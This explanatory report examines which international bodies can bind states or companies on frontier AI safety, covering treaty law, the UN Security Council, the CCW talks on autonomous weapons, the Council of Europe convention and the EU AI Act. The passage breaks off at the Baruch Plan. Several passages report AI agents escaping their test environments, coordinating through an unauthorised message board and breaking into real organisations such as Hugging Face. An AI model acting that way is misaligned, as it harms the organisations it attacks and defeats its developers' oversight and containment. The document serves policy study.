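# Binding international decisions on AI safety, and the US–China dialogue on AI security

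## What makes an international decision binding, and what would it decide about AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) crosses borders easily, but the laws that apply to it are mostly national. Since 2023, governments have discussed the dangers of the most capable systems at a series of summits, at the United Nations, and in direct talks between the United States and China. These meetings have produced many statements but created few obligations. Whether any international body could oblige a state or a company to act depends partly on politics and partly on fairly old rules about how states acquire obligations to each other.

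An international decision is binding if it places a legal obligation on states or companies. Soft law means the declarations, principles and pledges that governments or companies endorse without taking on such an obligation. The decisions discussed here concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. AI safety means preventing harm from a system's own behaviour or failure, and AI security means preventing its misuse, theft or use in attacks. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security.

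In 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, broke into the computer systems of real organisations while the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic were testing them. Both companies paused part of their training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for international cooperation on the pace of development, and OpenAI and xAI also backed some kind of slowdown, but neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed willing to follow, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026).

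### How a state becomes bound

Because there is no world legislature, a state takes on most of its international obligations by agreeing to them, usually in a treaty. The rules about treaties are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, itself a treaty, which dates from 1969 and entered into force in 1980. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* notes that much of the Convention codifies customary law, meaning practice that states already regarded as obligatory. This matters for the two countries at the centre of the AI question because only China, which joined in 1997, is a party to the Convention. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though it accepts many of its rules as custom.

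States usually consent to a treaty in two stages. A government's representative first signs the text, which signals support and an intention to proceed. The state later ratifies it, confirming that it accepts the treaty as law, after getting whatever approval its constitution requires. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate must approve, which is one reason presidents often prefer other kinds of agreement. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* also allows quicker routes, such as signature alone or an exchange of documents, and a state that did not sign can still join by accession.

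Even then, the treaty binds no one until it enters into force, which happens on the date or after the ratifications its text specifies. Drafters can make that condition very hard to meet. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states, including the United States and China. Both have signed but neither has ratified, and the treaty is still not in force three decades later.

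A state can also limit its consent by making a reservation, a statement on signing or joining a treaty that excludes or changes a provision for that state alone. When China joined the Vienna Convention, it made a reservation to the article that sends certain disputes to the International Court of Justice or to arbitration. Many arms-control treaties also allow a party to leave after a period of notice. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in August 2019, six months after announcing that it would.

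### Four things that people call an agreement

Press reports use "agreement" and "decision" loosely, for texts of very different legal weight.

- A treaty obligation binds the states that have consented to that treaty, and no others.
- A decision by a body that a treaty has empowered binds the states that joined the treaty, because they agreed in advance to accept the body's decisions. A state may then find itself bound by something it dislikes. The best-known case is the UN Security Council, which can bind every UN member state, and not only the fifteen that sit on it, when it acts under Chapter VII of the UN Charter.
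- A recommendation comes from an organisation that has the authority to advise its members and not to command them. Most resolutions of the UN General Assembly are of this kind.
- A political declaration is a text that leaders or ministers endorse together without meaning to create law.

The line between a treaty and a political declaration is hard to draw, and the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing international law, is still working on it. In June 2026, the chair of its drafting committee, Rolf Einar Fife, presented five provisional conclusions in *Non-legally binding international agreements* (2026). The committee defined a non-binding agreement as a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. The participants' intention determines whether an agreement is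 binding, whatever its title. A reader looks first for an express statement of that intention in the text. If there is none, the wording, the circumstances of adoption and the participants' later conduct all count, and no single one is enough.

Fife cites a maritime dispute between Somalia and Kenya as a warning against relying on labels. The two governments called their text a memorandum of understanding, a title diplomats often choose for non-binding arrangements, but the International Court of Justice held in 2017 that it was a treaty.

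The committee considers an explicit clause stating that a text is not binding "normally sufficient" to establish that it is not. Some members wanted such a clause to create a presumption, while others feared that this would let governments write obligations and then disown them in the last paragraph. The wording leaves room for exceptions when a text disclaims legal force but also, for instance, sets up a procedure for settling disputes. The committee has postponed to a later session the list of indicators to use when a text has no such clause. An arrangement between Washington and Beijing to warn each other of AI accidents could therefore be binding or non-binding, depending on what the two governments write and how they then behave.

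### Legal force, enforcement and companies

An international decision can be legally binding even when no one can enforce it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours, and that it owed reparations. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. In 2016 an arbitral tribunal under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea, and China declared the award null and void. Both rulings were binding, but no higher authority could make either government comply, and none would be able to enforce a decision about AI against them.

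Legal force still matters, though it has to be assessed separately from compliance. A breach of law gives other states grounds for countermeasures, and it gives domestic courts and legislatures a basis for action. States also sometimes comply with soft law. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which is not a treaty, have for decades written its guidelines into their own export rules.

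The other complication is that private companies build nearly all frontier AI, while treaties bind states. A treaty therefore usually reaches companies through national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each party to prohibit people and firms on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids states to do, and to make violations a crime. A chemical manufacturer that breaks the ban can then be prosecuted under national law. An AI treaty would probably work the same way, so its effect on OpenAI or DeepSeek would depend on the statute that Congress or the National People's Congress passed, and on the regulator that applied it. The European Union is the main exception, since its regulations apply to companies directly.

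A company's pledge at a summit has even less legal weight. The drafting committee excluded private entities from its definition, so the pledge does not count even as a non-binding international agreement. It is soft law unless a national law or contract gives it force.

### What a decision on AI could require

Proposals for international decisions on AI safety vary widely in what they would ask of developers. Five measures can be ranked roughly from lightest to heaviest.

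1. Notify an incident. A government would have to tell others when an AI system had caused serious harm or come close to it. Developers could carry on as before. The hard part is agreeing on what counts as serious, and on how much a warning must reveal about the system or about the weakness it exploited.

2. Test before release. A developer would have to run set tests for dangerous abilities, or let a public body run them, before anyone else could use the model. Such testing already happens without an international duty. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model's launch and four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to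 let anyone download it. A binding rule would have made the launch wait for the result, and would have had to settle which results were bad enough to stop it.

3. License large training runs. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than a certain amount of compute, the computing work that goes into it, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Much would hang on where the line fell. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek's R1, and marks the first two figures as speculative. A threshold of 10²⁶ would have caught only Grok 4 among the three. Even a line ten times lower would have missed R1, the Chinese model that shook stock markets in January 2025.

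4. Cap compute. Here no permission is available: nobody may go above the limit while the cap lasts. The limit could apply to a single training run or to all the AI chips that a country or company operates.

5. Halt a project. An authority would order a named developer to stop a training run or to withdraw a model from use. This asks for the most, since someone must judge a particular system, quickly and probably against the developer's wishes. It also has a physical limit. Once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, no order can retrieve the copies.

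Whether a measure is legally binding does not depend on how much it commits governments to do. For example, two governments could sign a treaty that obliges them only to report incidents, or promise to halt dangerous projects in a joint statement that has no legal force.

### Why the United States and China matter most

Any of these measures would mainly affect developers in the United States and China. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States. The strongest challengers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, are Chinese, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A treaty without both governments would leave out most of the systems it was meant to cover.

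The chips are even more concentrated, and on the American side. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips in California, and factories in Taiwan make them with Dutch machines. To keep the best chips from China, Washington uses export controls, which require a government licence to sell certain goods abroad. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei, the Chinese alternative, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese developers make up part of the shortage by renting chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, which US rules have begun to restrict, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A licence or cap that applied only to chips in China would not cover the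 work done on those rented chips.

How far Chinese models trail American ones depends on the measure. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, they lagged by seven months on average from 2023 to 2025, ranging from four to fourteen. In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. Epoch AI's independent index supports a figure close to CAISI's, which readers might otherwise distrust because CAISI is part of the US government.

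The reports that China has caught up rest mostly on score differences. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index had found a gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. In July, Kimi K3 beat the top models of Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of web-programming tests, which led Axios to publish *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By mid-September, Kimi K3 had slipped from third to ninth in a general ranking as newer models appeared, according to The Korea Times. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence calculated a gap of 3% on the LiveBench test, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

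I would not read too much into such percentages, and neither should a negotiator.

On LiveBench, Anthropic's best score was 83.4 and DeepSeek's was 81.1, which put DeepSeek sixth. When scores are this close, a two-point difference can represent months of work. Tests of particular skills can also show a much wider gap. In a simulated attack on a company network, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. On 41 tasks that required a working exploit of a web browser's software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

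By late November the gap seemed to be widening again. Tom's Hardware reported scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index, although a recent change of method had lowered the Chinese models' scores. It also cited an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between two slightly older models, and suggested that the lag could reach nine months. Six to nine months is probably the best estimate for the end of 2026.

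That figure affects what each government might accept. A compute cap would constrain American companies first, since the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. But a lasting cap on total chips could keep China in second place. Amodei has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and should therefore make that lead as large as possible. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that this approach would work. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If Washington is worried about losing a race in general, and about China's electricity, talent and factories as much as its models, a few more months of lead will not make it more willing to accept a cap or a halt.

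## Which existing bodies can bind anyone on AI today?

Five bodies have made rules that apply to AI or have the legal power to make them. They differ in whom they can bind, which subjects they can make rules on, and who can block them.

| Body | Whom it can bind | On what | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | All 193 UN member states | Threats to international peace | Any of the five permanent members, or any seven of the fifteen members together |
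| UN General Assembly | No state, outside the UN's own budget and organisation | Any subject, but only by recommendation | A majority of the states voting, or a third on important questions |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | States that accept a particular protocol | Weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately | Any of the 128 parties |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | States that ratify it | Effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Each state, for itself alone |
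| European Union | Companies that put AI models on the EU market | Safety, transparency and copyright | The EU's courts, but no single government |

### The Security Council

The UN Security Council has wider powers than any other international body. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, member states agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 puts that duty above their obligations under other treaties. Only part of what the Council adopts is binding in this way. The Council is giving an order when it cites Chapter VII and "decides" that all states "shall" do something, but it is usually giving advice when it "urges" governments to act.

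Before the UN Security Council can issue a binding order under Article 41 of the UN Charter, it must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has interpreted the term broadly. In 2014, it found that the Ebola epidemic in West Africa was such a threat. Article 41 then allows the Council to choose measures short of armed force. It lists cutting off trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations as examples, but the Council can choose other measures.

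Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, a substantive Security Council decision needs nine votes out of fifteen and no vote against from the United States, China, Russia, France or Britain. A decision can still pass if one of the five abstains, a practice the International Court of Justice accepted in 1971. The same paragraph requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but not on decisions under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto a Chapter VII order aimed at itself.

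Most Chapter VII orders deal with one crisis, but the Council has twice used the same power, both times early in this century, to write general rules for every country with no end date.

The UN Security Council first made general rules for every state after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Seventeen days later, all fifteen members voted for Resolution 1373, which ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge. A treaty on terrorist financing already existed, but too few states had ratified it for it to take effect. The resolution immediately made some of the treaty's main duties binding on every state.

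Resolution 1540 followed in April 2004, after investigators exposed the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's trade in nuclear technology. It obliges states to prohibit private persons and groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control materials and exports that might help them do so. Pakistan, then an elected member, objected to the Council acting as a world legislature but voted for the resolution. Both resolutions rely on committees that collect national reports and cannot punish a state for doing too little. Two decades later, many governments still lack some of the laws that resolution 1540 requires.

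The five permanent members found these resolutions easy to support because none of them wanted to protect terrorists or smugglers, and because they already had most of the necessary laws, which left most of the work to other countries.

Suppose a government proposed a Security Council resolution on dangerous training runs. The Council might determine, under Article 39, that AI models outside their developers' control threaten international peace. It might then require every state, under Article 41, to forbid unlicensed training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and to refuse a licence to any developer whose earlier models had failed set tests. Some lawyers would object that a company's training run is not a threat to peace in the Charter's sense. Given the Ebola resolution and the break-ins of 2026, the Council could probably find that it is, and no court routinely reviews such findings.

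If the resolution passed, the United States would have to license OpenAI and Anthropic, and China would have to license Moonshot and DeepSeek. A company would have no new duty until its own country changed its law. American courts have declined to apply Council resolutions directly, so Congress would probably have to pass a statute.

But the resolution would almost certainly not pass. The burdens that fell on other countries in 2001 and 2004 would this time fall mostly on two states with a veto. The Trump administration opposes any global regulatory body for AI. Russia objects too. Its deputy ambassador told the Council in September that states should decide on controls at the national level, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report by 尚 and 谭 (2026) for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

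A narrower text would have better prospects. In September 2026, Amodei proposed to the Council agreements that every member state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, as dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reported. Trump had told the General Assembly a year earlier that he wanted to use AI to verify the existing ban on such weapons. But the proposal would add little to existing law. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to make these weapons by any means, and resolution 1540 obliges all states to forbid private groups to do so. A new resolution would matter only if it put duties on the companies whose models could help make these weapons, such as testing for that ability before release.

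The veto protects only the five permanent members of the Security Council. If Washington and Beijing agreed that a data centre in a third country was dangerous, and the other three did not object, the Council could order that country to shut it down. It did something similar in 2006, when it ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can refer nuclear violations to the Council, but no agency has that task for AI. Since the frontier developers are in the United States and China, an order to a third country would not bind them.

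### What the Council has done about AI so far

Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. According to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*, China did not want AI to turn into a "runaway horse", while the United States objected to its use for censorship and repression. The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired another meeting on AI in December 2024. Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) counts 19 speakers in a little over two hours.

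South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired a third Security Council meeting on AI on 24 September 2025. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio briefed the members, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, was sceptical, noting that the Council's permanent membership reflects the world of 1945 and that AI changes faster than diplomats can reach consensus. The membership is the more serious obstacle, because the Council can move quickly when its five permanent members want to. It adopted resolution 1373 seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

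On 23 September 2026 France convened the first Security Council meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses. France was in effect arguing that the subject falls within the Council's remit, and this argument could one day support a finding under Article 39.

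Industry speakers asked for more international rules than the American government did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Besides the ban on AI-made biological weapons, Amodei asked for common testing standards and an international mechanism to report serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, also wanted stronger rules on disclosing incidents, though he might have been expected to ask for more after OpenAI's agents attacked his company in July. He saw a bigger danger in a few companies and countries holding all the powerful AI, and he warned against "fear-based narratives".

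Bengio told the members to reject the companies' claim that they are trapped by competition. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, he said the race "is the product of choices" and urged governments to set up binding international frameworks. Among the permanent members, France came closest to agreeing. Its foreign minister asked for common rules within the UN and stronger oversight. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wanted governments to build their own expertise and share good practice.

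The meeting produced no binding decision. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, such as a vote to hold a meeting, which helps explain why the Council can discuss AI every year without acting on it. Even non-binding statements are hard to agree on. When the Council met on 11 September 2026, 25 years after the attacks on the United States, members were due to adopt one on terrorism. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that the talks on it had been tense, partly because of new language on technology.

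Latvia, which presided over the Security Council in November, scheduled a ministerial debate on technology and conflict for the 24th. Latvia and Greece also created an informal expert group on emerging threats, which was due to hold its first meeting that month. But Latvia's ambassador said the Council did not intend to write global rules for AI and that this task remained with the General Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*.

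### The General Assembly, its panel and its dialogue

The UN General Assembly cannot bind states on AI by itself. All 193 members have a vote and none has a veto, but its resolutions on the conduct of states are recommendations. It can adopt the text of a treaty and open it for signature, as it did with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, after India had blocked the text in a negotiating conference that worked by consensus. Each state still had to decide whether to join.

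The UN General Assembly's first decisions on AI were nearly unanimous. In March 2024 it adopted an American draft resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI without a vote, and in July it did the same with a Chinese draft on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity. In August 2025, again without a vote, it set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the two institutions through which the UN now deals with AI.

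The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They assess existing research on AI's capabilities, benefits and risks, and report once a year. The General Assembly asked for reports that inform policy without prescribing it, so the panel cannot set standards, inspect laboratories or demand companies' test results. The mandates of the panel and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance also exclude military uses of AI.

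The second Trump administration opposed even this. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, but the United States had no veto, and the panel began its work.

The UN scientific panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. It also reported a lack of reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. Its members said governments may miss the chance to act if they wait for clear evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report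 on AI governance* (2026). The panel counted more than 40 existing AI governance frameworks and guidelines and found that hardly anyone tests whether they work, as WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reported. The first full assessment is due in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*.

The panel can move faster than that schedule suggests. In September it published a brief on how OpenAI's agents left their test environment, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face. But it depends on what companies and outside investigators choose to disclose about such cases.

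The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Governments, companies, academics and civil society took part, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). Under the Assembly's resolution, the co-chairs write a summary of each session. The governments do not negotiate a treaty there, and the summary does not bind them.

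Interest in AI at the UN has grown quickly, but agreement has declined. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 speakers in the Assembly's general debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. In November an Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57, even though the draft would create no obligations if the full Assembly adopted it. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*, in Russian, reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, which relies on a UN press release, reports 47. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua sponsored the text with Russia, and the United States and the European Union objected to it. The draft affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military AI, and the Assembly was due to take it up in December.

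### The talks on autonomous weapons

Military AI, which the Assembly kept out of the panel's mandate, has its own forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has separate protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving the strike, for more than a decade. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation says in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that the subject came to the UN in 2013 through a report by the human rights investigator Christof Heyns.

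Autonomous weapons already fall under international humanitarian law, which requires whoever uses them to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. But there is no protocol with specific prohibitions on these weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Before the review conference of November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements that such rules could contain, but left open whether the rules would be binding.

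The convention's parties decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a proposal. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed negotiating a treaty. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel several formal sessions. The talks ended without a ban, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported.

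On 21 November the parties agreed to two more years of work, in which the experts are to draw up an instrument and recommend its legal form. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in an Assembly committee had called for negotiations a month before.

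Nakamitsu has a point, since the parties had previously agreed only to discuss the subject and now have to produce a text. But the three states that refused a binding mandate can also reject a binding protocol in 2028. If a protocol were adopted, it would take effect after twenty states had accepted it and would bind only the states that accept it.

Governments that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Campaigners and sympathetic states did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under the convention had disappointed them. Both treaties are in force, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined either one.

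An autonomous weapons protocol would do little to regulate frontier AI. Some autonomous weapons do not use AI, and the proposed rules concern how armed forces choose and attack targets. They would not apply to a company training a model of any size.

### The Council of Europe's convention

A binding treaty on AI in general exists, at least as a text. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, helped negotiate it, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*.

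A state that ratifies the convention must ensure that AI activities, from design to retirement, are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must protect elections and democratic institutions from misuse of AI, ensure that people are told, where appropriate, that they are dealing with an AI system, and give people a way to seek redress when an AI system violates their rights. It must also have a procedure for assessing and reducing risks. Article 16 requires the state to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but lets it decide whether to impose one.

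Companies that act for a public authority have the same obligations under the convention as the authority itself. For all other companies, a government can either apply the convention's rules or address the risks by other suitable measures, and it must declare which it has chosen. The second option was a compromise with countries, above all the United States, that did not want the convention to govern their private sector. A government could therefore ratify the convention and change little for its AI developers, as long as it could show some measures that served the convention's purpose.

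For the most dangerous systems, the convention's exceptions matter more than its rules. No party has to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, as long as these respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. Most of what worries people about a frontier training run happens before the system is available for use. If the run had a military customer, the defence exemption would apply as well.

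The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. Many have signed, including the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, Israel and, under President Biden, the United States. Ratification has been slow. The European Parliament backed the EU's accession by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, but the EU's governments still had to give final approval, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. When North Macedonia signed, it said a legal analysis would have to come before any ratification, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. Coverage of the convention mentions votes and signatures but no entry into force, so as of December 2026 it is safer to assume that it does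 not yet bind anyone.

No state can veto the convention once five states agree to be bound by it, but its reach would still be limited. The Trump administration has shown no interest in ratifying it. China took no part in the negotiations, so it could join only after the convention is in force, and only if the existing parties unanimously agree to invite it.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024, a regional law, is the nearest thing to a binding power over frontier developers. It binds companies directly because member states have transferred part of their law-making power to the EU by treaty. It covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, including the US and China.

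All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for models so capable that they could cause large-scale harm across the Union. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to carry this risk. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 is above that threshold and DeepSeek's R1 is below it. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model trained with less compute on other grounds.

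Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which people try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft and attack, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Releasing the model under an open licence does not remove these duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. This matters for the Chinese companies that let anyone download their models.

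A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have signed it. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but it still has to meet the duties in the Act.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission now enforces the duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents and information under Article 91. If these do not settle the matter, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and, if necessary, its source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict the model or take it off the market (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models,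 block market access*).

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that deliberately or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request or refuses access. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

No government can veto such a fine. The company can challenge it before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

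### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, less than a month after it gained the power to do so. Accounts differ on who received what. Arab48 reports that more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, had to explain their safety and security measures. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a more detailed legal account, describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, outside evaluation and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If Mondaq is right, the figure of more than 30 reflects the Commission's interest in copyright more than in dangerous AI.

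In October, after the summer's break-ins, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had escaped from their test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the two companies had since changed their risk assessments. Their replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

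In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission has not yet penalized either company.

The Act may not cover these incidents. Lawyers dispute its reach, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, and the text supports both sides. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents were being tested when they broke out. But Article 2 does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and Article 55 obliges developers to deal with systemic risks that stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. The companies can reply that they meant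 to test in a closed environment, and that Article 55 did not yet apply to a model they had not released.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who takes a middle position. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but they become applicable if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as the official believes happened with Hugging Face. This would make a developer's duties depend on whether its precautions had already failed, although a duty to assess risks is most useful before they fail. If the Commission goes ahead, the Court of Justice may have to decide whether the Act governs how companies develop frontier models or only how they sell them.

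The EU's AI Act does not let regulators license a training run in California or cap the compute a company uses. It covers the two lightest measures an international decision might require, incident reports and testing, and also lets regulators remove a model from the EU market. A developer can avoid that power by not selling in Europe. Meta withheld some models from the EU in 2024 because of the bloc's data rules. For most large companies, the European market is too valuable to give up altogether, though they might well delay a release there.

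The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. The exclusion follows from the EU's founding treaties, which leave national security to the member states, so the Commission could not remove it by interpreting the Act more broadly. The Act still covers the civilian uses of a commercial model that an army also uses, but it would not cover a model built only for the Pentagon or the People's Liberation Army, regardless of how dangerous the model was.

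Pressure from Washington may matter as much as any of this. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal investigations to add to the tension. He can threaten tariffs, so the Commission has to weigh a fine against the trade dispute it could cause. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, has so far been blunt, saying that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

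## How would an agency modelled on the IAEA work for AI?

The European Commission is the only body with binding powers over AI today that can examine a frontier model, and its authority covers only the European market. People who want inspectors with a worldwide mandate usually point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency has strong rights to inspect but very weak powers to stop anything, and governments took almost 25 years to agree on those inspection rights.

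### The Baruch Plan and the agency that came instead

The first proposal for an international nuclear agency went much further than the IAEA does. In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and would license and inspect other nuclear activities. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Any country that cheated would face punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

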